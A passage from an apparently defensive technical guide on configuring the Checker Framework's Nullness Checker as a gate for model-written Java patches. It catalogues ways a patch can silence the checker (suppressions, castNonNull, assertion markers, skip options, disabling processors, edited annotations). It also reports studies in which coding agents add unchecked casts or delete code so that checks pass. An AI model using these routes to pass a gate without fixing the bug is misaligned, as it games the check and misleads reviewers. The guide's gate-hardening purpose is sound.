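    names[0].length();     // accepted, but throws: names[0] is null
}
```

Java prevents the ordinary version of this problem by testing every value stored in an array at run time, but this test doesn't catch null, because Java allows null in any array of references. The option `-AinvariantArrays` makes the checker reject the call to `blank`. With this option, the checker would also reject the call if `blank` only printed the array, which is harmless, because it can't determine whether a method writes to an array it receives.

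A new array causes a simpler problem. Java fills it with null, whatever its declared type:

```java
Person[] team = new Person[10];    // accepted
team[3].email();                   // accepted, but throws: slot 3 is empty
```

With `-Alint=soundArrayCreationNullness`, the checker rejects the first line. A programmer then has to create an array whose elements may be null, fill it in a loop, and assign it to a variable of type `Person[]`. The checker can't verify that the loop filled every slot, so the programmer has to suppress a warning on the final assignment even when the code is right. The developers leave the option off by default because it produces so many false positives.

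This option is easy to omit or disable by accident. The manual's main list of strict options leaves it out, so the checker would still accept the code above with everything in that list turned on. The option is also a value of `-Alint`, and the checker uses only the last `-Alint` on the command line. If a build file later adds `-Alint=redundantNullComparison` for style reasons, that disables the array check without a warning. To keep both checks on, the two values must be in a single `-Alint` option, separated by a comma.

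Casts open a similar hole in collections. The checker normally refuses to treat a list of nullable strings as a list of non-null ones, but by default a cast gets round this:

```java
List<@Nullable String> found = new ArrayList<>();
found.add(null);
List<String> names = (List<String>) found;    // accepted
names.get(0).length();                        // accepted, but throws
```

The option `-AcheckCastElementType` requires the element types on both sides of a cast to match. It therefore also flags safe casts to a list of non-null elements, for example when the program has already removed any nulls. A program can also convert the list through a raw type, which is a plain `List` with no element type. By default the checker ignores element types it infers for raw types, and `-AignoreRawTypeArguments=false` makes it compare them.

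The manual's FAQ describes the Checker Framework as "sound for arrays and casts". Judging by the options just described, this is true only if someone changes the defaults.

### Purity annotations

A method call normally cancels any refinement of a field. Programmers can prevent this by declaring that a method is harmless, with one of three annotations:

- `@SideEffectFree` means that the method makes no change its callers could observe. It may still update a private cache.
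- `@Deterministic` means that the method returns the same result every time it receives the same arguments. The results have to be identical under `==`, so two equal but separate objects don't count.
- `@Pure` means both.

The checker relies on these annotations and by default doesn't compare them with the method's body. In this example the annotation is false:

```java
class Session {
    @Nullable Person user;

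    @SideEffectFree
    void log() { user = null; }    // accepted

    void greet() {
        if (user != null) {
            log();
            user.email();          // accepted, but throws
        }
    }
}
```

The option `-AcheckPurityAnnotations` makes the checker examine the bodies, and it would reject `log`. The developers leave it off by default because of its high false positive rate, and plan to turn it on once they have written a better analysis. A typical false positive is a `hashCode` method that caches its result in a field. The definition of `@SideEffectFree` permits this, but the check rejects any field assignment in a method with that annotation.

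The checker treats that `hashCode` method as pure even without an annotation, because purity is inherited. The annotated JDK marks `Object.hashCode` as `@Pure`, so every method that overrides it counts as `@Pure` too. With the check off, inheritance creates a risk that searching the patch for purity annotations won't reveal. Suppose a programmer correctly declares `find` in `Directory` as `@Pure`, so that code may test `find(id)` and then call it again. A model later writes a subclass whose `find` deletes each entry after the first lookup. The patch contains no purity annotation, but the checker still assumes that both calls return the same result. On a subclass object, the second call returns null and the program crashes.

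Other annotations preserve a refinement without requiring the same trust. A field declared `@MonotonicNonNull` never goes back to null once it has a non-null value, and the checker rejects any later assignment of null to it. The annotation `@EnsuresNonNull("user")` on a method specifies that `user` is non-null when the method returns, and the checker verifies this against the method's body. Where either annotation fits, it is safer for a gated project than `@SideEffectFree`.

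### Fields that other threads change

By default the checker assumes that only one thread runs at a time. It accepts this code:

```java
if (user != null) {
    user.email();    // accepted; throws if another thread intervenes
}
```

If a second thread sets `user` to null after the null check and before the call, the program throws a null pointer exception. A test is unlikely to expose this error because it depends on timing.

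With `-AconcurrentSemantics`, the checker assumes that any field can change at any moment, so testing a field no longer establishes much about its value. The checker therefore reports an error for the code above, and for the same pattern in every class that only one thread uses. Eclipse's null analysis makes this assumption by default, which "cripples" the analysis of code inside methods, according to the Checker Framework manual. Testing a local copy of the field works here too, and a language model should have little trouble making this mechanical change.

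### Gaps that no option closes

Some trusted annotations have no strict setting. `@FieldInvariant` lets a subclass declare that an inherited field is never null, even though the superclass allows null. The checker accepts this without verifying that the subclass's constructors supply a non-null value. `@Covariant` declares that a generic class returns elements but never accepts new ones, so the checker allows more conversions between element types. The checker doesn't verify this declaration either, and a false `@Covariant` on a list that accepts new elements would recreate the problem with covariant arrays.

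Newer Java features are another gap in the guarantee. According to the Checker Framework (2026) changelog entry for October 2023, the tool runs on Java 21 but "does not yet soundly check" all of that version's new features. The changelog has no later entry, up to version 4.1.0 in May 2026, announcing that the gap has closed, though individual bug fixes may have narrowed it.

Bugs in the checker can also weaken the guarantee. Until March 2023, it kept some refinements after method calls that might have invalidated them. When the developers released the fix, they warned users to expect more errors in existing code. Patches that passed under an old version may fail under a new one, so a gate's owner should recheck the whole project after each upgrade.

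### Options that weaken the check

The settings described so far are unsound unless tightened. Other settings are off by default and make the checker less strict when switched on. The developers offer these mainly to teams that are just starting to annotate a project, or that want to find some bugs and don't need a guarantee.

- `-Awarns` turns errors into warnings, and the compiler prints only the first 100 warnings by default. A gate that searches the output for them will miss the rest unless it raises the limit with `-Xmaxwarns`.
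- `-AassumeKeyFor` makes the checker assume that every key a program looks up in a map is there. The expression `people.get(id).email()` then passes for any `id`. Normally the checker accepts it only if it can establish that the map contains the key, for example from an earlier call to `containsKey`.
- `-AassumePure` treats every method as if it were `@Pure`. The failed repair of `emailOf`, which tested one call to `find(id)` and then used the result of another, would pass. `-AassumeSideEffectFree` and `-AassumeDeterministic` each assume half as much.
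- `-AassumePureGetters` makes the same assumption only for methods that take no arguments and have names like `getName` or `isOpen`. It goes by the name alone, so it also covers a `getNext` method that removes an item from a queue each time.
- `-AinvocationPreservesArgumentNullness` assumes that a value passed to a non-null parameter is still non-null after the call. The developers added it in the same release as the bug fix of March 2023, and say that the assumption holds for most code.
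- `-AassumeAssertionsAreEnabled` makes the checker rely on every `assert p != null` in the code. Java skips assertions at run time unless somebody starts the program with the option `-ea`.
- `-AsuppressWarnings` silences chosen kinds of error throughout the program. `-AskipUses` and `-AskipDefs` silence errors about chosen classes or inside them. The class patterns match any part of a name unless the programmer anchors them, so `-AskipDefs=Mail` excludes `Mailer`, `MailQueue` and everything in a package called `oldMail`.
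- `-Astubs=sometimes-nullable.astub` loads a stub file that permits null wherever a JDK method sometimes accepts it. `-Astubs=collection-object-parameters-may-be-null.astub` does so for collection methods such as `contains`.

A build can also stop running the checker altogether. The compiler option `-proc:none` turns off all annotation processors, including the checker. Less obviously, if a project starts the checker through a configuration file, the compiler ignores that file when its command line contains any `-processor` option. A patch that uses this option to add an unrelated tool therefore also removes the nullness check, and the build will probably report fewer problems than before. A gate can guard against this by regularly compiling a small file with a known null error and confirming that the build fails.

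### The treatment of requireNonNull

`Objects.requireNonNull` is a standard Java method that returns its argument, or throws a null pointer exception if the argument is null. A model told that `find(id)` may be null could write:

```java
String emailOf(String id) {
    return Objects.requireNonNull(find(id)).email();
}
```

The Nullness Checker rejects a call to `requireNonNull` with a possibly null argument, because the annotated JDK gives the parameter a non-null type. The developers argue that annotations should describe the values a programmer intends, and nobody intends to pass null to a method that always throws on null. They write that adding the call never prevents a crash: "your code still crashes, but with a slightly different stack ...". The method's real use is that the new trace may help a developer find the bug.

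Moderne, a company that sells tools for changing code automatically, publishes *Apply sound fixes for NullAway findings*, which fixes errors reported by Uber's NullAway, a checker that is faster than the Checker Framework but isn't sound. The tool reads NullAway's report and wraps `requireNonNull` around each possibly null value that the program dereferences or passes to a non-null parameter. The documentation says this preserves behavior because the call "throws exactly when the original code already would".

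When the code dereferences the result, as in `find(id).email()`, the original and rewritten versions both throw a null pointer exception for an unknown id. The repair therefore removes the error from the checker's report but leaves the crash in the program.

The claim can fail for an argument. Suppose a method `record(Person p)` declares its parameter non-null, but its body only adds `p` to a log, which also works for null. The original program called `record(null)` and carried on. After the rewrite, it throws an exception before `record` starts. Moderne's fix can also introduce an exception in a method that returns null when the method it overrides is declared to return a non-null result, because the fix wraps the returned value too. The original code violated its own annotations in these cases, so the team may want an early exception, but it is a change in behavior.

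The option `-Astubs=permit-nullness-assertion-exception.astub` makes the Nullness Checker equally permissive. According to the Checker Framework changelog, since January 2023 this option has stopped the checker from reporting null pointer exceptions inside methods like `requireNonNull`. A gate that uses it will accept the version of `emailOf` above.

With Guava, Google's widely used Java library, the same problem arises without any option being set. Its method `verifyNotNull` also throws an exception when it receives null, but Guava's own annotations declare the parameter nullable, and the checker uses them as written by default. If the gate rejects a model's call to `requireNonNull`, the model could call `verifyNotNull` instead and avoid that error. The Checker Framework's developers publish an annotated version of Guava that has the same code but declares the parameter non-null, and a team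 can adopt it by changing one name in the build file.

### Choosing settings for a gate

Turning on every strict option at once would make the guarantee as strong as the tool allows, but it would probably weaken over time. Each false positive that nobody can code around ends in a suppression, and the checker accepts suppressed code without verifying it. False positives are less of a problem when a model wrote the patch, since the model can try again, so a gate can use stricter settings than a team would choose for its own work. The settings for libraries and threads seem the best place to start, because nearly every project depends on unannotated libraries and tests are least likely to catch errors that depend on timing.

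| Setting | Default | What it lets through | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries without annotations | Results count as non-null | A library method that returns null | `-AuseConservativeDefaultsForUncheckedCode=bytecode`, or a correct stub file |
| Fields and threads | One thread at a time | A field that another thread sets to null after a test | `-AconcurrentSemantics` |
| Purity annotations | Trusted | A method that changes a field despite `@SideEffectFree` | `-AcheckPurityAnnotations` |
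| Array subtyping | Covariant | Null stored in a non-null array by another method | `-AinvariantArrays` |
| New arrays | Accepted with non-null elements | Slots that the program never filled | `-Alint=soundArrayCreationNullness` |
| Element types in casts | May differ | A list containing null, cast to a list of non-null values | `-AcheckCastElementType` |
| Raw types | Inferred element types ignored | The same list, passed through a plain `List` | `-AignoreRawTypeArguments=false` |
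| `requireNonNull` | Possibly null argument rejected | Nothing, unless a stub file permits it | Keep the default |
| Guava's `verifyNotNull` | Guava's own annotations | A possibly null argument, which still causes a crash | The annotated version of Guava |
| `-AassumePure`, `-AassumeKeyFor` and similar | Off | When on, code that relies on a false assumption | Leave off |
| `-Awarns` | Off | When on, every error, if the gate looks only at the build result | Leave off |
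| `-AskipDefs`, `-AskipFiles` and similar | Nothing skipped | When on, any error in the excluded code | Leave off, or anchor the patterns |

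## Casts, suppressions and edited annotations in a patch

Even under strict settings, a patch can silence the checker with a suppression in the source code. The Checker Framework developers compare a suppression to a Java cast, which lets a programmer override the type system based on information it lacks. A language model can write the same suppression without having any such information.

### Suppressions in the source code

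The usual form is the annotation `@SuppressWarnings("nullness")`. Java allows it on declarations but not on statements or expressions, and it covers everything inside the declaration:

- On a local variable, it covers the expression that gives the variable its first value, but not later uses of the variable.
- On a method, it covers the whole body.
- On a class, it covers every field and method, including methods that somebody adds years later.

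```java
@SuppressWarnings("nullness")
@NonNull Person p = find(id);    // accepted because of the suppression
p.email();                       // accepted because p is declared non-null
```

Without the explicit `@NonNull`, the local variable could hold null, so the first line would be legal even without the suppression, and the checker would report the error at `p.email()`, which the suppression doesn't cover.

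The string in `@SuppressWarnings` selects which errors to hide. `"nullness"` hides everything the Nullness Checker reports, `"nullness:dereference.of.nullable"` hides one kind of error, and `"all"` hides every error from every checker. A programmer can also leave out the checker's name and part of the error's key, as in `@SuppressWarnings("dereference")`, which a gate that searched patches for the word `nullness` would miss. With the option `-ArequirePrefixInWarningSuppressions`, the checker ignores any suppression that doesn't name a checker. The search then only needs to look for checker names, including `allcheckers` and the names of the smaller checkers that the Nullness Checker runs for initialization and map keys. Java also accepts a named constant in place of the quoted string, so a plain text search can still miss a suppression.

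Two other suppressions work in the middle of a method. The first is the non-null cast, a call to the method `castNonNull`. The checker treats the result as non-null, and the argument too, so a call on a line of its own also covers later uses of the variable:

```java
Person p = find(id);
castNonNull(p);
p.email();    // accepted
```

When given null at run time, `castNonNull` throws an `AssertionError` if Java's assertions are enabled and returns null otherwise. EISOP's *Class NullnessUtil*, which documents this method in a variant of the Checker Framework, reserves it for cases where the programmer definitely knows that the reference isn't null.

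The second is a marker inside the message of an assertion:

```java
assert p != null : "@AssumeAssertion(nullness): ids come from the directory";
```

The checker assumes that `p` is non-null from this line on. Unlike an ordinary assertion, the marker works whether or not assertions are enabled. A reviewer could easily mistake it for part of an error message.

A project can also define its own `castNonNull` by giving a method the same annotations. *Class NullUtil* documents a class of such methods in Checkstyle, a Java style checker. A patch that adds such a method needs one visible suppression, but later patches can call the method any number of times without containing a suppression that a search for `castNonNull` or `@SuppressWarnings` would find.

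### Suppressions in the build file

A patch can also silence errors by adding skip options to the build file. If it added `-AskipUses=Directory`, the checker would still check `Directory`, but it would accept `emailOf(id).trim()` in `Mailer` even if `emailOf` is declared to return a nullable string. With `-AskipDefs=Directory`, the checker would report the error in `Mailer` but none inside `Directory`.

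Each skip option has an opposite, such as `-AonlyUses`, which silences errors about every class except the ones it names. The developers warn that `-AonlyUses` can have unexpected results. If its pattern doesn't match Java's own library, the checker hides every warning that involves a library class such as `String` or `Object`. A patch that set it to the project's own package might appear to focus the check while hiding those warnings.

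### Three kinds of cast

The non-null cast is really a method call. Java's own casts, which put a type in parentheses before an expression, work differently.

A cast to a non-null type, such as `(@NonNull Person) find(id)`, also makes the checker treat the value as non-null. Java ignores the annotation at run time, so a null passes through the cast. The checker reports this cast only as a warning, with the key `cast.unsafe`, and compilation succeeds. With an ordinary cast, `(Person) find(id)`, using the result without a null test is still an error, because the checker treats the type in a cast as `@Nullable` by default.

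The third kind is Java's unchecked generic cast, which changes the element type of a collection. Java doesn't keep element types at run time, so the virtual machine can't verify such a cast. By default the checker accepts it without a warning, as in the earlier example of a list containing null. Java's compiler doesn't warn about a cast from `List<@Nullable Person>` to `List<Person>` either, because the two types are the same without the annotations.

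| What the patch contains | What the checker reports by default |
|---|---|
| `find(id).email()` | Error |
| `((Person) find(id)).email()` | Error |
| `((@NonNull Person) find(id)).email()` | Warning |
| `castNonNull(find(id)).email()` | Nothing |
| The first line, inside a method with `@SuppressWarnings("nullness")` | Nothing |
| `p.email()` after an assertion about `p` with the `@AssumeAssertion` marker | Nothing |
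| A cast from `List<@Nullable Person>` to `List<Person>` | Nothing |

A gate that fails only on errors would therefore accept five of these seven lines. The compiler option `-Werror` makes the build fail on any warning, which catches the cast to `@NonNull Person`. It also fails the build on Java's own warnings, so a team with many of those may prefer to search the compiler's output for the cast warning. The option `-AshowPrefixInWarningMessages` makes that search easier by printing the warning's key as `nullness:cast.unsafe`.

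A patch can suppress even this warning with an annotation that looks harmless. Java programmers write `@SuppressWarnings("cast")` to suppress the Java compiler's warnings about unnecessary casts. Because `cast` also matches part of the Nullness Checker's key `cast.unsafe`, the annotation suppresses that warning too, unless the gate requires checker names in suppressions.

### A wrong cast in the directory

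The harm from a suppression can appear far from the line it covers. Suppose that somebody asks a model to add name badges to the directory project. The model writes a `Badge` class and, because `find` may return null, a second lookup method in `Directory`:

```java
    Person require(String id) {
        return castNonNull(find(id));
    }
```

```java
class Badge {
    private final Person owner;
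    Badge(Person owner) { this.owner = owner; }
    String text() { return owner.email(); }
}
```

Another class creates a badge for each guest with `new Badge(directory.require(id))` and prints them all later. The checker reports nothing. Here is what happens for a guest called `zoe`, who isn't in the directory:

1. `find("zoe")` returns null, and `castNonNull` passes it on because assertions are off.
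2. `require` returns null, although its return type excludes null.
3. The `Badge` constructor stores the null in `owner`. The checker accepted this call because it read only the signature of `require`.
4. When the program prints the badges, `text()` calls `owner.email()` and throws a null pointer exception.

`Badge` contains no suppression and would pass under the strictest settings. The stack trace includes `text()` and the printing code, but not `require`, which had returned long before. In the soundness proof's terms, the heap stopped being good at step 3, when a null entered a non-null field, and after that no method that reads the field has any guarantee. A test could expose the mistake at step 1 only if it looked up an unknown id with assertions enabled.

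### Changing an annotation

A patch can also remove an error by changing an annotation. This is often the right repair, as it was for the return type of `emailOf`. The checker compares each annotation with the method's body and callers.

It also compares methods across classes. If a method accepts null, every method that overrides it must accept null too. If a method never returns null, no overriding method may return null. The changes to a signature then have these effects:

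| Change | In the method's body | At its callers | In methods that override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return type from `@Nullable Person` to `Person` | Error if it may return null | None | Error if they still declare `@Nullable` |
| Return type from `Person` to `@Nullable Person` | None | Error where they need a non-null result | None |
| Parameter from `@Nullable Person` to `Person` | None | Error where they may pass null | None |
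| Parameter from `Person` to `@Nullable Person` | Error if it uses the value without a test | None | Error if they still require a non-null value |

The changes in the middle two rows can also cause an error at the method's declaration, if the method overrides one that never returns null or one that accepts null. All of this depends on the gate compiling the callers and subclasses as well as the changed file.

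The checker cannot compare an annotation with a method's body when there is no body, as in an interface. Guava once declared that the `add` method of its `Multiset` interface accepts null. Some implementations do, but others throw an exception. The checker would then let any caller pass null, and it would report the mistake only if somebody ran it on an implementation whose own signature excluded null. Guava's maintainers later corrected the annotation.

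Combining an annotation change with a suppression removes the comparison deliberately:

```java
    @SuppressWarnings("nullness")
    Person find(String id) {
        return people.get(id);
    }
```

The patch deletes `@Nullable` from the return type of `find` and hides the resulting error in the body. Every caller of `find` now passes the checker even if it doesn't test for null. The false annotation can also cause damage through the optional check `-Alint=redundantNullComparison`, which warns about null tests on values that can't be null. This check would flag the callers' remaining null tests as unnecessary, and a model that cleaned up those warnings would delete the tests that kept the program from crashing.

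Other annotation changes are harder to spot in a patch. `@DefaultQualifier` on a class or package changes the meaning of every unannotated type in the places it names, for example by making all fields nullable. One line can therefore change the specification of many fields, although it doesn't create a hole in the checking, because both nullness rules still apply. The checker also treats more than 40 annotations from other tools as equivalent to `@Nullable`, including some with different names, such as `@CheckForNull` and `@MaybeNull`, so a gate that looks for annotation changes needs the whole list.

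An accurate annotation may still be a poor choice. If a model responds to each error by adding `@Nullable` to another return type, each method leaves its callers to handle null, and the checker accepts every step. The checker's developers advise programmers to write annotations from the documentation before running the checker, rather than in response to its errors, because otherwise people make changes just to satisfy the tool. A gate that sends errors back to a model until the patch passes reverses this order, since the model sees the errors first and then adds annotations.

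### How suppressions accumulate

The most detailed evidence on suppressions concerns tools other than nullness checkers. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, a tool that reports likely mistakes and breaches of coding conventions. The projects contained about 6.7 million lines of code. In ten of them, the researchers also traced individual suppressions through up to 1,000 commits per project. To learn why people suppress warnings, they added 46 student projects in Java and JavaScript, checked with Checkstyle, PMD and ESLint.

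The 46 Python projects contained 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 for every 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. In the ten projects with traced histories, the number of suppressions generally grew over time. Developers removed many within a year, but some stayed for more than eight years.

In the ten projects, 50.8% of the suppressions (952 of 1,873) no longer hid any warning. Usually someone had fixed the code but left the suppression in place. In 99 cases Pylint's developers had renamed the warning, so the old suppression had no effect.

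A leftover suppression can hide a new mistake. Hu and colleagues looked for suppressions that hid more warnings after a commit than before it, and found 59 in 1,537 histories, which together hid at least 184 extra warnings. One, at the top of a test file, originally covered three warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines below it. Six of the 59 hid no warnings until a later change introduced some. Of the 59, 34 covered a whole file, although such suppressions were only about 6% of those in the latest versions of the ten projects.

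The Python study's rates probably don't carry over to nullness. More than a third of the suppressions concerned naming and style, where a wrong suppression seldom crashes a program. The study also left out warnings filtered through configuration files, a method that 26 of the 46 projects used. But wide suppressions also cover code added later, and `@SuppressWarnings` on a Java class works the same way. If a patch adds a method to such a class, the method gets no nullness check, even though the patch contains no suppression. A wrong suppression also does more harm with a sound checker, because a single one can void the guarantee for code elsewhere.

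### What coding agents do with type checks

Coding agents, which are language models that edit a project and run commands with little supervision, seem to override type checks more often than people do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (patches submitted for review) by agents with 269 by people. All of them made type-related changes in TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript. TypeScript's `any` type turns off checking for a value, and its `!` operator is a non-null cast.

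Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and people 0.24 times. Agents also used `!` and other unchecked casts more often than people did. The counts varied widely, so a minority of patches with many uses of `any` probably account for much of the gap. One agent, GitHub Copilot, removed `any` more often than it added it. The researchers counted uses per pull request, so the agents' figure would be higher if their patches were longer. They also relied on text patterns and an older model, GPT-4o, to select the pull requests, and they didn't determine whether each `any` silenced a real error.

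Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. For people's pull requests, the figures were 25.3% and 2.6%, and the remaining 72% were presumably still open. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's, so the agents' higher overall acceptance rate is doubtful evidence that reviewers overlook these overrides.

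Agents may also write more code that hides failures while the program runs. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by language and size, for patterns such as catching an exception and carrying on. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each and the human files 0.242. Exception handling showed the largest gap, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files, while the human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks. Parris wrote the scanner and set its severity levels by rule of thumb, and the sample has no Java. A nullness checker gives some protection against such code, because it still reports a possible null dereference inside a `try` block that catches the null pointer exception.

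A model can remove an error by deleting the code that contains it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted rule violations in 25 pull requests and had three Claude models repair each one five times, using reports from a commercial checker. When the checker didn't look for deleted files, Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model, cleared the violation in 17 of 125 runs by removing or emptying a newly added file or undoing the change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 29. With a check for deleted files, the figures fell to 0 and 2. The experiment used planted violations, only two of the pull requests were in Java, and Wynter's company sells the checker. Still, a nullness gate has the same weakness, since a deleted class contains no nullness errors.

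Telling the agent not to add casts or suppressions or edit annotations may not be enough. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) covers 4,550 agent pull requests in 81 projects and reports that agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time. Only 4.7% of the pull requests had such instructions, and logging differs from type checking, but the result favours putting rules in the gate as well as the prompt.

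None of these studies counts nullness suppressions in Java, so they don't establish how often an agent would write `castNonNull` to get past a gate.

### When a suppression is right

A gate can't ban suppressions outright, because a sound checker rejects some correct programs. For example, the Nullness Checker has no annotation for a list whose elements are non-null at even positions and possibly null at odd ones. Checkstyle has helper methods for a similar case. It represents a Java program as a tree, and if the program compiles, every method has a node for its parameters, even if the method takes none. The signature of the method that looks up this node allows a null result, but Java's grammar guarantees that the node exists. The documentation tells programmers not to use the helpers for values that really may be null.

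The developers of the Nullness Checker recommend that before suppressing an error, programmers write out in plain language why the code can never fail. They then turn each step of that argument into an annotation, such as `@EnsuresNonNull` for a method that sets a field. They should suppress the error only if a step has no matching annotation or the checker can't verify it, and they should state that step in a comment. If they can't write the argument, the code has a bug or is too complicated.

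A model that isn't allowed to suppress an error may add a null test that can never fail and invent a value to return from it. The developers advise against such tests because they mislead readers. They make one exception, for a test that only throws a descriptive error:

```java
    Person require(String id) {
        Person p = find(id);
        if (p == null) {
            throw new IllegalStateException("No person with id " + id);
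        }
        return p;
    }
```

The checker accepts this version of `require` without any suppression, because `p` is non-null by the last line. The program still stops when it looks up `zoe`, so the underlying problem remains. But it stops inside `require` with an error message that includes the id, and no null reaches a `Badge`. For a patch written by a model, this is a better default than `castNonNull`.

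### Gate rules for suppressions

The model should not be able to edit the list of files to compile, the gate's build settings or the stub files, and a person should approve any patch that needs to change them. Wynter's experiment likewise gave the agents read-only access to the rule files.

New suppressions should also be narrow. A gate can reject `@SuppressWarnings` on a class and require the checker's name and the full error key everywhere else. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that either fixes or suppresses warnings from SonarQube, another analysis tool. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to prefer single-line suppressions, since one on a class may hide warnings about code added later.

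Each new suppression needs a reason beside it. The developers consider "a.f is not null" useless as a reason, because the suppression already implies it. A good comment explains why, for example that the code tested `a.f` earlier and nothing since could have changed it. *AgenticTyper* (2026) takes a similar approach for TypeScript. When its agents can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, they insert a suppression comment that either marks a bug for a person to review or explains why the code is valid. A gate can verify that a comment exists but not that it's true, so the comment gives a reviewer something to check but shouldn't count as evidence by itself.

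The option `-AwarnUnneededSuppressions` reports each `@SuppressWarnings` that suppresses no warnings. It considers only suppressions that name a particular checker, so it works best with `-ArequirePrefixInWarningSuppressions`. It doesn't cover `castNonNull` or `@AssumeAssertion`, so somebody has to review those by hand periodically. The gate should also flag any changed line inside an existing suppression, because if the change introduces an error there, the suppression hides it and the option no longer reports that suppression as unneeded.

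People still need to review the remaining cases, which are new suppressions, changed annotations and deleted files. They can't realistically read everything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 69% of 202 surveyed developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code written by agents, and that half of the respondents already required extra human review for high-risk changes. A nullness gate can pick out the high-risk lines automatically. It can also show the reviewer the error each suppression hides, by removing the suppression from a copy of the project and rerunning the checker.

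## What nullness checkers have caught and missed in real Java code

A strict gate takes effort to set up and run, so a team needs to know roughly how many real errors a nullness checker catches. Researchers have measured this in three ways. In a case study, they run the checker on a program, deal with every warning and count the bugs they found. With crash data, they count the failures users still experience in code that passed the checker. With a collection of known bugs, they count how many the checker reports, which measures its recall (the share of real bugs it finds). The same checker can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

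### Case studies of the Checker Framework

*Practical Pluggable Types for Java* (Papi, Ali and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Checker Framework and tested its Nullness Checker on three programs. *Building and Using Pluggable Type-Checkers* (Dietl, Dietzel and colleagues, 2011) added two larger programs. Programmers annotated each program and reran the checker until no warnings remained, handling each warning by fixing a bug, adding an annotation or suppressing a false positive.

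| Program | Lines of code | Annotations written | Bugs found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation File Utilities | 4,640 | 107 | 4 | 5 |
| Lookup, a text search tool | 3,961 | 35 | 8 | 4 |
| The Nullness Checker itself | 10,798 | 167 | 2 | 45 |
| Google Collections, a library that later became part of Guava | 78,000 | 936 | 9 | 362 |
| Daikon, which infers properties of programs from test runs | 222,000 | 2,872 | Over 90 | 365 |

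Google Collections was the hardest case because its developers had already written 45,000 tests and used FindBugs, a popular bug-finding tool, to look for null errors. Dietl and colleagues still found their first bug within five minutes. For each of the nine bugs they found, they wrote a small program that followed the library's documentation and made the library throw an exception. Seven of the nine involved a subclass that rejected null where its parent's documentation allowed it, as with `Multiset.add` above. They also found 154 missing `@Nullable` annotations, which they counted separately as documentation errors.

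Finding these bugs required 362 suppressions, or about 40 for every bug that could crash a program. Most false positives in these studies came from facts that the annotations can't express. For example, two fields in Lookup are always either both null or both non-null, so testing one is enough, but the checker requires a test of each. Some causes of false positives have since been fixed. In 2008 the checker rejected a map lookup that directly followed a successful `containsKey` test, but by 2011 it could recognize that pattern.

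Papi and colleagues also ran FindBugs, JLint and PMD, three bug-finding tools, on Lookup. None of them found any of the eight bugs. FindBugs gave one false warning, JLint gave eight and PMD gave none. A later version of the comparison, in Ernst's lecture, lists nine bugs and adds the 2017 versions of Eclipse and IntelliJ. Without annotations, neither found any of the nine.

This comparison is biased towards the Checker Framework. The eight bugs were the ones it had reported, so it could not have missed any of them. Somebody had also written 35 annotations for it and none for the other tools. The result shows that a checker with annotations can find bugs that tools without them miss, at least in one small program. It can't show how many crashes those bugs would have caused.

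Dietl and colleagues also watched 28 first-year students use the checker on their own coursework, which averaged 9,000 lines per student. Before the students ran the checker, the staff's tests had found null pointer exceptions in five students' programs, and still found them in three after a round of feedback. Afterward, the tests found none. Every student fixed at least one null error.

However, students got past the checker in some methods, fewer than two per student on average, by replacing the exception with other wrong behavior, such as silently doing nothing when a value was null. They had to reach zero warnings to finish the assignment, and a model whose patches must pass a checker faces the same requirement.

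### What NullAway leaves out

Uber's NullAway already works as a gate for code written by people. It runs on every compilation of the company's Android code and blocks any change that causes a nullness warning. Banerjee, Clapp and Sridharan (2019), in *NullAway*, explain that they wanted a checker fast enough for every build, with few false positives, and gave up soundness to get it. NullAway keeps the dereference rule and the flow rule but leaves out several of the checks behind them:

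- **Initialization.** NullAway checks that constructors set every non-null field, but not what their helper methods read before then. It would accept the faulty `Person` class, whose constructor calls `makeLabel` too early. It also assumes that any method marked `@Initializer` runs before an object's other methods.
- **Side effects.** NullAway treats every method as pure. It would accept the earlier `Session` example even if `log()` had no false `@SideEffectFree` annotation.
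- **Arrays.** NullAway assumes that arrays never contain null.
- **Unannotated libraries.** NullAway assumes that their methods accept null and never return it. The Checker Framework's default is stricter only about arguments.

Banerjee and colleagues justify most of these choices by pointing to how Uber's programmers write code. Most classes that hold data are immutable, so a method call can't change their fields, and programmers rarely use arrays of references. A null test usually comes just before the dereference it protects. For libraries, Banerjee and colleagues considered the opposite assumption, that any unannotated method might return null, but rejected it because the false positives made the tool unusable on a large codebase.

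Banerjee and colleagues measured build times on 18 open-source projects totaling about 164,000 lines. On average, a build with NullAway took 1.15 times as long as one with no nullness checking. The figure was 2.8 for Eradicate, an older checker from Meta that Uber had previously used, and 5.1 for the Checker Framework. They think the Checker Framework is slower partly because it does more, including full checking of generic types and map keys, and partly because its developers designed it to make new checkers easy to write.

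The Checker Framework's extra checks gave 404 further warnings on code that NullAway had passed. Banerjee and colleagues inspected 122 of them and judged that none could cause a null pointer exception. Of these, 79 concerned calls to unannotated code, 30 initialization, and 8 arrays or purity. The other 5 were in places where somebody had suppressed NullAway's own warning. However, all 18 projects already used NullAway, so their developers had fixed whatever it could find, and they may have chosen it because it suited their code.

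### The crashes that remained at Uber

To find out what NullAway missed in practice, Banerjee and colleagues collected every null pointer exception from Uber's Android apps over 30 days, which gave 100 distinct stack traces.

| Cause | Traces |
|---|---|
| Android or Java standard library | 38 |
| Other third-party libraries | 16 |
| Uber libraries built without NullAway | 10 |
| Calls to methods that throw an exception on null, such as Guava's `checkNotNull` | 14 |
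| `@SuppressWarnings` | 3 |
| Changes made after the check, such as a library writing null into a non-null field | 17 |
| Other | 2 |

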